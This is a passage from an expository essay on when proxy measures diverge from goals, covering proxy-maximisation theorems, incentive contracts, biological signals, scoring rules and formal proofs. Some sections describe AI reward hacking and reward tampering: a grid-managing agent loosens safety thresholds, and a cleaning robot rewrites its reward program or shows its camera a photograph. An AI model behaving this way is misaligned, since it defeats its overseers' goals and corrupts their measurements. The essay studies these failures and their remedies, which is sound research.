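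The ideal loss shows how much it would be worth giving up to pursue the goal itself. If assessing beauty reliably used up the equivalent of 2 points, the planner could achieve 6.64 − 2 = 4.64, which beats the 4.25 from maximising happiness alone. But a planner who starts with 3 units of each already has 6, so leaving things as they are is better than either. Someone comparing the goal with its measure can miss this by assuming that the planner should maximise something.

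### The long run and the route there

These results describe only where maximisation ends, not how long it takes or what happens on the way. The table follows one possible route, starting from 3 units each. The planner first uses up the spare resources and then trades beauty for happiness without wasting anything.

| Stage | Happiness (the measure) | Beauty | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
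| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Back to the starting value | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Highest possible score | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

On this route, pursuing the measure helps at first. A planner who stopped when happiness reached 4 would have done no harm, and the whole net loss comes from the last quarter of a unit of happiness. The theorem also allows for a wasteful planner who does harm from the beginning by destroying beauty for a tiny gain in happiness.

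Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a similar rise and fall for a website that recommends content. The goal is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, and the site starts with 1, 1, 7 and 7, in that order, for a total of 16. If the site maximises only revenue plus engagement, the total may first rise to as much as 20, with each feature at 5, but it ends at about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero. By symmetry, maximising the sum of any other two features would lead to the same final total.

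Real systems may never reach the final state. Neth notes that other forces, such as natural disasters or the actions of other people, also change the features, and that a planner may not have enough control to push any feature to its minimum. He thinks it is unwise to rely on this, because outside changes can just as easily move the world into a state where the measure no longer works. Someone may also replace the measure before it does much damage, but only if they notice what it omits.

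### Measures that register every feature

Adding the missing features to a measure does not guarantee a match, because their weights can still be wrong, but sometimes the loss is small. Suppose the limit is still 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, the goal is 2x + y, and a planner who does not know the weights maximises x + y. The result is worth 9.97, about 2% less than the best possible value of 10.21. Leaving y out of the measure would have given 8.50.

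But if a feature's weight is low enough, including it in the measure makes no difference to the outcome. When the goal is x + y, maximizing the measure x + 0.05y still leads to the state without any beauty. A small increase in beauty from there would reduce happiness by about 1/19 (0.053) as much, which is more than beauty's weight of 0.05 in the measure.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study when measures that register every feature can be catastrophic. They call a measure catastrophic if strong enough optimisation, by any method, is certain to reduce the goal's expected value to its lowest level.

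The simplest result concerns a finite number of states, each with a value between 0 and 1. For example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. Three of the four possible settings are worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, is worth 0. If a measure scores the first three correctly but gives the crash a 1, choosing the highest-scoring setting causes the crash. Designers might accept any measure that agrees with the goal on a large enough share of states. If no state is worth the maximum of 1, a catastrophic measure can pass this test whenever they tolerate even one error. If several states are worth 1 and the goal takes at least three different values, a catastrophic measure needs more errors, because it has to lower the score of every perfect state as well as raise that of the worst.

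This result concerns the worst case. A measure with one error could equally well score the third setting at 0.3 instead of 0.4, which would do no harm. A high rate of agreement does not guarantee safety, but the result does not show that a typical measure with few errors is dangerous.

### How much information a safe measure needs

Marklund and colleagues, who proved that a highly capable agent can do worse than a random one, approach the problem by counting information. They describe a software agent that runs an electricity grid and is scored partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which raises the risk of a severe blackout. A designer who notices this can add safety margins to the measure. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can correct almost any single failure this way, but argue that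 far too many failures are possible to list in advance.

The mutual information between a measure and a goal is the number of bits by which knowing the measure reduces uncertainty about the goal. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent builds its measure from a message of k bits, the measure contains at most k bits about the goal. For example, a measure based on people's choices between the answers in a million pairs contains at most a million bits about their preferences.

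Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. One is the best average result an agent can achieve without knowing anything about the goal or its environment. The other is the average result of perfectly maximising a score unrelated to the goal, which they assume is much worse. They choose a threshold between the two and call any average result below it catastrophic. The threshold can be as high as the result of acting without any knowledge, so a catastrophe in this sense need not be the end of civilisation.

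A simplified case shows how the theorem works. Suppose every outcome is worth either 1 or 0, only one in 1,000 is worth 1, and the value of one outcome reveals nothing about that of any other. The outcomes fall into 1,000 groups. Circumstances will make just one group attainable, but the designer has to settle the measure before knowing which. The agent will then choose the outcome with the highest score in that group. For the result to be good half the time, the measure has to contain an average of at least

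0.5 log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits

about each group. Since information about one group is no help with another, this comes to about 4,000 bits.

In general, an agent avoids catastrophe only if the measure contains at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

bits about the goal. Here v is the threshold, and w is the average result of maximising an unrelated score, plus half of that result's standard deviation. To find p, take the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and choose the outcome for which this chance is highest. In the simplified case p is 1/1,000, and w can be just the average, 0.001.

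Marklund and colleagues think the required amount of information is prohibitive. They estimate that specifying one outcome for a software agent, which means everything it will ever observe, might take terabytes, and that a safe measure might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. This overstates the theorem, because the formula gives the number of bits needed to pick out an acceptable outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to describe it in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is acceptable, about ten bits are enough. Even if p were one in a billion, the bound in the simplified case would be 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The true p could be much smaller, because an outcome is a complete history, but nobody has estimated it for a real system.

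The theorem also assumes that the goal's values for different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the rest. Human goals are not like this, since someone who wants fewer rats does not have to evaluate every arrangement of rats separately. To account for this, Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known categories. All outcomes in a category have the same value, but the values of different categories are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching a category instead of a single outcome.

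They argue that this helps little if similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. If all outcomes in a category are attainable together or not at all, p does not change. But broad categories often contain outcomes attainable in different circumstances. For example, a doctor can often bring about some recovery, even though they can rarely bring about one exact course of recovery. For a category like that, p may be close to 1, and the bound shrinks to a few bits.

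Two further assumptions are that what the agent can attain gives no information about what the designer values, and that the designer fixes the measure before the agent learns about its environment. The theorem also applies only to goals that depend on outcomes and not on how the agent achieves them.

A perfect match is still possible for a simple goal. If a designer's goal is one of 1,000 possibilities, ten bits are enough to identify it and construct an exact measure. The theorem yields a large number only when the goal is too complex for a short rule to summarise.

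### Why a less capable agent can do better

Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a very uninformative measure can be useful to an agent that does not pursue it too hard, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent begins by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the goal or the environment. It then favours policies with higher scores, multiplying the probability of each by e^(λf), where f is the policy's expected score, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The choice stays random when λ is zero and concentrates on the highest-scoring policies as λ grows.

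For any positive amount of information, there is a measure containing no more than that amount and some positive λ for which the agent does better on average than any uninformed policy. The proof uses a measure made of a tiny fraction of the true value plus independent noise. Increasing λ slightly from zero shifts probability towards policies with higher scores, which are on average slightly better. The result requires finitely many policies and outcomes. It also requires some chance that the policies the agent starts with differ in true value, because otherwise the agent would gain nothing by favouring one over another.

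The law guarantees only that a suitable measure and λ exist. A measure that tends to favour worse policies would make even a weak agent do worse than random choice. The gain may also be tiny, and the proof gives no way to tell how far λ can rise before the agent starts to do harm.

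## Measures that the measured party can change

Goodhart and Lucas both warned that a relation which has held for years can fail once someone acts on it.

### Why a reliable correlation can break

The standard example comes from economics. For years, unemployment in several countries tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. Some economists concluded that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In 1976, Robert Lucas explained why this may not work.

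Suppose that employers and workers agree on wages in advance and expect prices to rise by 2% a year. If prices rise faster, firms earn more from each sale while paying the agreed wages, so they hire more people. Suppose also that unemployment is 6% when inflation is as expected, and half a point lower for each point of unexpected inflation. Years with 4% inflation will then have 5% unemployment, and years with no inflation will have 7%. If unemployment is plotted against inflation, the points will lie exactly on a straight line.

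If the government now aims for 4% inflation every year, unemployment falls to 5% at first. But workers soon expect 4% and ask for wages to match, and unemployment returns to 6%. The line described the past correctly, but it held only while people expected 2%.

Lucas argued that a model can be good at forecasting and still be useless for comparing policies. A forecast works if the old pattern continues, but a new policy gives people a reason to change the decisions that produced that pattern. The critique applies less to relations that do not depend on such decisions, such as the amount of coal a furnace needs to melt a tonne of iron. Economists who accepted the critique tried to rebuild their models on technology and basic preferences, which they thought a change of policy would not affect.

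### Causes, common causes and effects

A correlation also doesn't show what will happen to the goal when someone changes the measure. Suppose a health insurer wants fewer of its customers to get lung cancer, so it offers a discount to those who score low on some measure. The measure could be how many cigarettes they smoke, how yellow their fingers are, or how much they claim for cancer treatment. All three may be closely correlated with lung cancer before anyone hears of the discount.

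Smoking causes lung cancer, so customers who smoke less to get an insurance discount also reduce their risk. Smoking also causes yellow fingers, but customers can scrub their fingers without giving up cigarettes. Treatment claims are an effect of the disease, and customers can lower them by not seeing a doctor.

A measure that causes the goal is the safest of these to reward, but a regulator can rarely measure the cause directly. An insurer, likewise, sees only how many cigarettes customers report smoking, or the traces of nicotine in their saliva. Both are effects of smoking, and customers can change them by lying or abstaining for a few days before the test.

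An effect of a goal can still measure it exactly if nothing else can change that effect. For example, the reading on a scale is an effect of a parcel's weight, and it stays accurate as long as nothing else presses on the scale.

### Jobs with several tasks

Employees can often change a score by shifting their effort towards it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) examined this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using the example of teachers whose pay depends on the results of tests that cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking.

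Suppose that a unit of either kind of teaching is worth 1, and that each extra unit of basic teaching displaces half a unit of creative teaching. The net gain from a unit of basic teaching is then

1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Leaving risk aside, the school should therefore reward basic teaching at a rate of 0.5, not 1. If creative teaching is worth 3 a unit, the net gain from a unit of basic teaching is −0.5, and the school should penalise good test results, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. But if each unit of one kind of teaching adds half a unit of the other, the best rate in the original example rises to 1.5. These figures assume that teachers do some creative teaching without extra pay.

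Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure how fast a builder works, but not how careful he is. Suppose the builder is content to work 40 hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care. If he takes no care, the job is worthless. For a fixed price, he will divide his time as the homeowner asks. But if he can earn even a cent more by working faster, he will spend no time on care. The fixed price is therefore better, even though the homeowner can measure speed.

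This result depends on the builder being completely indifferent between tasks. A builder with a little professional pride would ignore a one-cent bonus and might respond only gradually to a larger one.

### The angle between measure and goal

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by how much they distort effort and how much risk they create. The effect of distortion is easiest to see by assuming that nobody minds risk, as *Formal Measures in Informal Management* (Gibbons and Kaplan, 2015) does in its summary of the model.

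Let a₁ and a₂ be an agent's efforts on two tasks. The goal's value is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, the measure is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, and the efforts cost the agent (a₁² + a₂²)/2. The agent receives a fixed sum plus b for each point on the measure. Another unit of the first effort brings in bg₁ and costs a₁, so the agent chooses a₁ = bg₁ and, for the same reason, a₂ = bg₂. The surplus, which is the goal's value minus the cost of effort, is then

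b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2,

where f·g = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ and |g|² = g₁² + g₂². The surplus is highest when b = f·g/|g|², and equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²) at that rate. The ideal efforts are a₁ = f₁ and a₂ = f₂, which yield |f|²/2. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the ideal surplus that the best bonus can obtain:

(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows from the same point.

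Suppose both tasks matter equally to the goal, so f = (1, 1), but the measure counts the first one twice, so g = (2, 1). The best rate is 3/5 = 0.6, and the agent chooses efforts of 1.2 and 0.6. These are worth 1.8 and cost 0.9, leaving a surplus of 0.9. The ideal efforts, 1 and 1, would be worth 2 and cost 1, so this measure yields 90% of the ideal surplus. The table compares it with three other measures.

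| Measure g | Angle to f = (1, 1) | Best bonus rate | Efforts | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0° | 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 100% |
| (2, 1) | 18° | 0.6 | 1.2 and 0.6 | 90% |
| (1, 0) | 45° | 1 | 1 and 0 | 50% |
| (1, −1) | 90° | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0% |

A measure that leaves out the second task still yields half the surplus, because the first task is also valuable. Only a measure proportional to the goal yields all of it.

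These shares assume that the regulator chooses the best rate. A higher rate can reduce the surplus. If the bonus on the measure (2, 1) doubles to 1.2, the efforts rise to 2.4 and 1.2. Their value doubles to 3.6, but they also cost 3.6, so no surplus remains.

Chance events do not appear in the formula for the share, so a high correlation does not guarantee a small angle. Suppose the state of the economy affects a company's sales and profits far more than its staff can. Sales and profits will then be almost perfectly correlated from year to year. But if staff can raise sales only by offering discounts that reduce profits, a bonus for sales will still do harm.

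Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, uses the cosine of the angle between a measure and a goal to express how much information the measure contains about the goal. Someone who works only for the measure still helps the goal to some extent if the cosine is positive, but harms it if the cosine is negative. Braganza assumes, but does not derive from his model, that the angle approaches 90° as systems become more complex.

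### Manipulation and tasks that interact

Some efforts raise the measure without advancing the goal. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping a single key, according to John and colleagues. If honest work and manipulation raise the measure equally, then f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The angle between them is 45°, so rewarding the measure yields at most half the ideal surplus.

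Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), applies this idea to the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank rewarded branches for selling more products to existing customers, which was profitable for years. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in only about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties and suffered far greater damage to its reputation. The model's surplus leaves out such losses, so it understates the harm manipulation can do.

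Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the squared cosine applies only if the tasks are independent and equally costly. Suppose the goal depends only on the first task, the measure counts both equally, and the efforts cost a₁² − a₁a₂ + a₂², so that work on each task makes the other easier. The ideal efforts are then 2/3 and 1/3, because some work on the second task helps with the first. The measure leads to an effort of 1/2 on each task, which obtains 75% of the ideal surplus, while the squared cosine would give 50%. The surplus depends on how closely the agent's efforts match the ideal ones, and the measure is only one influence on those efforts.

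The agent's own values also affect its choices. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, argue that a company with both financial and social goals may do best to appoint a manager who cares too much about whichever goal the company measures less well. The company can then offer a strong bonus for the other goal without distorting the manager's choices. In Baker's model, a rate of 0.5 on the measure (2, 1) produces efforts of 1 and 0.5. A manager who would put another 0.5 into the second task for its own sake would choose the ideal efforts of 1 and 1, even though the measure is inexact.

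### Giving the agent the whole outcome

Economists' standard solution to distorted measures is to let the agent keep the entire outcome in return for a fixed fee. They call such an agent the residual claimant. For example, a taxi driver who rents a cab for the night and keeps the fares gains the full value of each extra trip. Holmström shows that a residual claimant who does not mind risk chooses exactly the effort that maximises the surplus.

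Franchising comes close to this arrangement. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profits. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to who owns the restaurant's long-term value. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect that value, whereas a franchisee owns it and so also needs strong rewards for current sales.

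Risk is the first obstacle to this solution, because outcomes depend on luck as well as effort. Suppose an agent who bears all the risk would produce 1 unit of value, but the burden of effort would be 0.5 and the burden of risk another 0.5, leaving no surplus. If the agent receives only half the outcome, effort falls by half, output falls to 0.5, and each burden falls to 0.125. The surplus is then 0.25, which is the highest possible in this example but only half of what it would be if the agent did not mind risk.

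A precise but distorted measure can therefore be better than a noisy one that is perfectly aligned with the goal. In Budde's version of the model, risk multiplies the share of the surplus by

1 / (1 + rσ²/|g|²),

where r is the agent's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the measure's error. If f = (1, 1) and rσ² = 4, the noisy measure (1, 1) obtains a third of the ideal surplus, while an error-free measure of the first task alone obtains half.

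Some noisy measures avoid this problem. Holmström gives the example of an outcome that equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If the right effort is 1, any outcome below 1 proves that the agent did too little. The employer can pay a fixed wage for outcomes of 1 or more and impose a severe penalty below that. An agent who makes the right effort bears no risk, even though the outcome doesn't show exactly how hard he worked.

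Such a penalty, like a large fee, may be more than the agent can pay. Few managers could buy the company they run. A manager who borrows the money and can go bankrupt keeps all the gains but bears only some of the losses, and so has a reason to gamble.

For many goals, the most serious obstacle is that no one can put a price on the outcome. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an agent cannot become the residual claimant if nobody can observe the benefit well enough. For example, a school cannot sell a teacher the value of her pupils' adult lives, and Hanoi could not have sold its residents the absence of plague. Even a restaurant's sale price is only a buyer's estimate of what it will earn. Making the agent the residual claimant can achieve exact alignment when the goal is money that the agent can collect, but it helps a regulator much less when the terminal value is something else.

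### Signals in nature

Many animals choose mates or avoid rivals on the basis of signals. Biologists call a signal an index if the animal cannot fake it. For example, a tiger that scratches a tree as high as it can reach leaves a mark that shows its size. Even an index matches only the quality that produces it. A large tiger may be old or ill, so a rival still has to guess how well it fights.

Another explanation for reliable signals, known as costly signalling or the handicap principle, is that fitter animals can sustain stronger signals. Suppose that redness s adds s to a male fish's reproductive success by attracting mates and subtracts s²/(2q) by harming him in other ways, where q is his quality. Selection then favours s = q, where the gain from slightly more redness equals the loss. Redness matches quality exactly, although the two have no direct connection. But if the loss is s²/2 for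 every male, selection favours a redness of 1 for all of them, and redness reveals nothing about quality. A reliable signal must therefore harm better males less, rather than just harm every male a lot.

Biologists disagree about how often nature meets this condition. Many treat costly signalling as an established principle, but Penn and Számadó called it an "erroneous hypothesis" in 2020. Supporters of costly signalling argue that animals deceived by unreliable signals would leave fewer offspring, so selection should remove such signals. Others, like Darwin, think a trait can spread simply because it is attractive. If females prefer long tails, their sons inherit long tails and their daughters inherit the preference, so both can become more common even if tail length is unrelated to health. John and colleagues note that conclusions often depend on which parts of the system researchers assume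 to be in equilibrium.

Red, orange and yellow colours in fish and birds show how a signal can become less reliable. Many females prefer males coloured by carotenoids, pigments that biologists often regard as reliable signs of fitness. But some male fish make other pigments that look similar and may take fewer resources to produce. Some male birds have feathers whose structure makes the same amount of pigment look brighter. As a result, females cannot always tell how much carotenoid a male has.

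In the example above, a trick that halves the burden of being red doubles the amount of redness that selection favours. If only some males have the trick, a male of quality 1 who has it will look like a male of quality 2 who doesn't. If all males have it, they all become twice as red and the ranking stays correct. Easier ways of becoming red therefore let males exaggerate the signal without necessarily making it useless. Males can also improve their ranking without changing colour. In many species, they prefer to display beside less attractive rivals.

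### Changing the measuring instrument

Every measure exists as a physical thing, such as a number in a ledger or a chemical in the brain. Anything that can reach it can change it without affecting what it is supposed to measure.

Dopamine is a measure that addictive drugs change. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, stresses that bursts of dopamine signal the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, not pleasure. This signal teaches the brain how much an action is worth.

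Suppose the brain starts with an estimate of 0 and adds half of each signal to it. If a food is worth 10, the first signal is 10 and the estimate rises to 5. The next signal is 5, and the estimate rises to 7.5. As the estimate approaches 10, the signal fades and learning stops. But if a drug triggers a signal of 10 regardless of the estimate, the estimate keeps rising by 5 with every dose, even if the drug is worth nothing.

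In real addiction, as John and colleagues describe it, repeated drug use makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine, so users need larger doses and other activities seem less worthwhile. They interpret this as proxy failure without deception, because patterns of activity in the brain compete for influence and the drug strengthens those that lead to its use. They also stress that addiction is not inevitable, since most people consciously control such impulses, and childhood experiences, laws and social customs affect the risk. Sacco sees a similar danger in products that companies design to increase dopamine release.

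In 2021, the computer scientist Tom Everitt and three co-authors published a causal account of the same problem in machine learning, which they call reward tampering. Their diagrams use arrows to show what an agent's actions can influence. The reward function, the rule that scores the agent, is stored on a computer, so the agent may be able to change it. If a path of arrows leads from the agent's actions through the reward function to its future rewards, an agent that maximises those rewards may have an incentive to alter the function. A path through the agent's sensors can create a similar incentive to falsify the function's input.

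Suppose a household robot earns one point for each clean room, and clean rooms are exactly what its owner values. The match is perfect as long as the robot can only clean. If it can also change its program to award itself 100 points for doing nothing, then doing nothing earns the highest score.

One remedy is to have the robot judge every plan by its current reward function. The robot then gains nothing by changing the program, because the current function gives no points for a dirty room. But if that function scores camera images, the robot can still earn points by holding a photograph of a clean room in front of the lens. The designer can remove this incentive too by basing the score on the robot's best estimate of how clean the rooms are. The robot would know that the photograph had cleaned nothing, but its score would be only as accurate as its estimate.

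## Cases in which measure and goal coincide

The cleaning robot's score matched its owner's goal perfectly until the robot could rewrite its own program. Some activities rule out such changes, so a measure can match a goal exactly by one of the eight standards. The clearest examples come from games, forecasting, control engineering and mathematics. In each, the match holds only within certain limits.

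### Checkmate and the reasons for playing

Chess players often judge a position by counting pieces, with a pawn worth 1 point and a queen worth 9. The count is a proxy for winning, since a player can give up her queen and win two moves later. Checkmate is itself a win under the rules, not just evidence of one. For a player whose goal is to win, the result of the game and the value of the goal are therefore identical.

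In a game, measure and goal coincide only when the result comes from legal moves. A chess player who shifts a rook while her opponent looks away may produce a position that looks exactly like checkmate, but she hasn't won. Nguyen's *Games and the art of agency* starts from the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Marathon runners, for example, want to reach the finish line by running the course. A camera at the finish is an inexact measure of who has done so, because it would also record someone who came by taxi.

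People may also play for reasons other than winning. Nguyen distinguishes achievement play, in which people want to win for its own sake or for what winning brings them, from striving play, in which they temporarily adopt the aim of winning because they value the struggle. He took up racquetball with his wife for their health and enjoyment. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he would have good reason to refuse, because he would win more often but the games would be one-sided and less fun. His number of wins is therefore a hackable measure of enjoyment.

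In some party games, the result exactly measures the players' temporary goal, winning, but hardly measures their lasting goal, such as social connection. In Bag on Your Head, players wear paper bags and stumble about trying to pull off one another's. The last person still wearing a bag wins, and the best part is watching how long she takes to notice. The game is only fun if everyone tries to win. Camp, discussing Nguyen's account, calls such lasting goals "self-effacing" because players cannot reach them by aiming at them directly and have to aim at winning instead.

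### Rewarding honest forecasts

An honest forecast is harder to recognise than checkmate, because only the forecaster knows what she believes. Since the 1950s, meteorologists and statisticians have developed scoring rules that nevertheless make honesty her best policy. The best known is the Brier score. If she reports a probability r of rain, her penalty is (r − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is p, she expects a penalty of

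p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Her report does not affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when r = p. The table shows the expected penalties for a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%. The last column gives her expected penalty under a rule that uses the distance between r and y instead of its square.

| Report | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty | Expected penalty without squaring |
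|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between the probability she reports and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. She does best by reporting what she believes, and the closer her report is to her belief, the lower her expected penalty. If the difference weren't squared, she would do best by claiming to be certain. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if the honest report is the only one with the best expected score. Such a rule and the goal of honesty have the same best option, judged by the forecaster's own probabilities.

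The match holds only for expected penalties. If it rains, a forecaster who said 100% scores better than one who honestly said 70%. The score also rewards honesty but doesn't show how much a forecaster knows. Someone in a desert who correctly gives a 1% chance of rain every day can expect a penalty of about 0.01, while an expert in a changeable climate may do no better than 0.21.

Most real forecasting contests give a prize to whoever scores best rather than paying forecasters according to their scores, so each forecaster aims to beat the others. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely and another who thinks it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens,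 which she thinks is 80% likely, and her expected penalty rises only from 0.16 to 0.18.

In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict American college basketball games, held on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. He modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no forecasting contest without an element of chance can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. A forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, but once her rivals' reports are fixed, there are only finitely many ways her winning can depend on the outcomes. At least two different reports must therefore give her the same chance of winning, so if she believes one, she loses nothing by submitting the other.

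Their solution is a lottery in which the scores set the odds. With two forecasters, each can receive a 50% chance of the prize plus half the amount by which her penalty is lower than her rival's. In the example, the first forecaster then estimates her chance of winning at 50.5% if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 95%. Honest reporting is again her best strategy, but the less accurate forecaster will often win. With many independent events, the organisers can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%.

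### Forecasts that influence the event

Proper scoring rules also assume that a forecast does not affect the event, an assumption that the computer scientist John McCarthy made explicit in 1956. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which this assumption fails. A forecaster must report the probability that there will be many Covid-19 cases. If she reports more than 50%, the authorities impose social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise they do nothing and there are many. Any probability she reports will be wrong, so there is no correct forecast for a scoring rule to reward.

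She can avoid this problem by forecasting many cases without distancing and few with it. Such a conditional forecast can be correct whatever the authorities decide, provided the forecast affects the number of cases only through their decision. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules do not reliably reward correct conditional forecasts either.

For example, suppose that policy A would leave a 50% chance of an outbreak, policy B would make one certain, and the authorities choose whichever policy has the lower forecast risk. If the forecaster is honest, they choose A and her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she claims that an outbreak is certain under A and only 99% likely under B, they choose B, the outbreak follows, and her penalty is 0.0001. As one remedy, Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding the forecaster for how well the decision turns out as well as for her accuracy.

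Scoring rules can mislead even when a correct forecast exists. In an example by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper reports p, the actual probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

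Reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are accurate once published, because they make the last term zero, but a report of 100% has the lowest expected Brier penalty. It raises the actual probability to 94.6%, for an expected penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a report of 10% or 90%. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore announce that a run was certain, even though that report is inaccurate and makes a run more likely than any other report would.

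Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions, the report with the best expected score is almost never accurate. When an event has two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on it, they construct scoring rules that bring that report as close to accuracy as the designer likes. They show that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

### Recovering a hidden state from readings

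An instrument's readings can sometimes determine exactly what a regulator cares about, even if the instrument does not measure it directly. Suppose an instrument records the position of a train moving at constant speed along a straight track. If the train is at the 100-metre mark now and at the 130-metre mark a second later, its speed is 30 metres per second. The train's position cannot be determined from speed readings alone, because a second train a kilometre further along, moving at the same speed, would always produce the same readings.

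In control theory, a system is observable if its outputs determine its internal state. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the concept for linear systems, for which there is a simple test. Let x be the state, a list of n numbers. At each step a matrix A turns it into the next state, Ax, and the instrument reads Cx, where C is another matrix. The successive readings are then Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on, and each provides equations for the original state x. The system is observable if and only if the matrix made by stacking

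C, CA, CA², …, CA^(n−1)

has rank n, which means that n of its rows are independent of one another. Later readings never help, because their rows are always combinations of the earlier ones.

The train's state consists of its position and speed, so n = 2. If the instrument reads position, the first row is (1, 0). The second is (1, 1), because the position a second later is the old position plus the speed. The rows are independent, so two readings are enough. If the instrument reads speed, both rows are (0, 1), so the second adds no information.

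The rank condition guarantees an exact answer only if A and C are known and the readings contain no errors. If each position may be off by a metre, the speed calculated from readings a second apart may be off by 2 metres per second. Taking the readings ten seconds apart reduces the possible error to 0.2 metres per second, but gives the train more time to change speed. A train that slows steadily from 35 to 25 metres per second also covers 30 metres in one second, so the two original readings fit it just as well. A third reading is enough to determine its speed if the train slows at an unknown but constant rate, but if the driver can brake at any time, no number of position readings gives the exact speed at any moment.

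For many goals, a regulator does not need full observability. A speedometer is an exact measure for someone who only wants to know whether a train is keeping to the speed limit, even though it does not show where the train is.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel is sound, it accepts a proof only if the formal statement follows from the axioms. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 formal statements that Google DeepMind researchers started, treats a solution as correct if and only if the kernel accepts it without forbidden axioms. If someone's goal is a valid formal proof of a given statement, a proof passes this test exactly when it meets the goal.

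Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, is software, so its soundness is an assumption. *Formal Conjectures* mentions one flaw that Lean's developers have since fixed. Its maintainers also run separate tools to catch submissions that pass the kernel's check by changing the meaning of a term in the statement. If the goal is truth instead of proof, the match holds in only one direction, because some true statements of arithmetic cannot be proved from the axioms.

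A larger gap can open between the formal statement and what the mathematician meant. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which a website now collects. Number 728 concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. It asks how far a + b can exceed n. An early version in Lean asked whether, for all positive constants C and ε, there are such numbers with a and b both greater than εn and

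a + b > n + C log n.

When ε is small, n = 1, a = 2 and b = 3 satisfy the conditions. Then a! × b! = 12, which divides 1! × 4! = 24. Since log 1 = 0, the right-hand side is 1 for any C, and a + b = 5 exceeds it. For larger ε, larger consecutive numbers also work. The kernel would correctly accept a proof based on these examples, but Erdős almost certainly meant to ask something harder. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* traced the mistake to the original wording, which had no upper limit on a + b. They added a limit of n + C′ log n, which excludes n = 1, and restricted the question to small ε.

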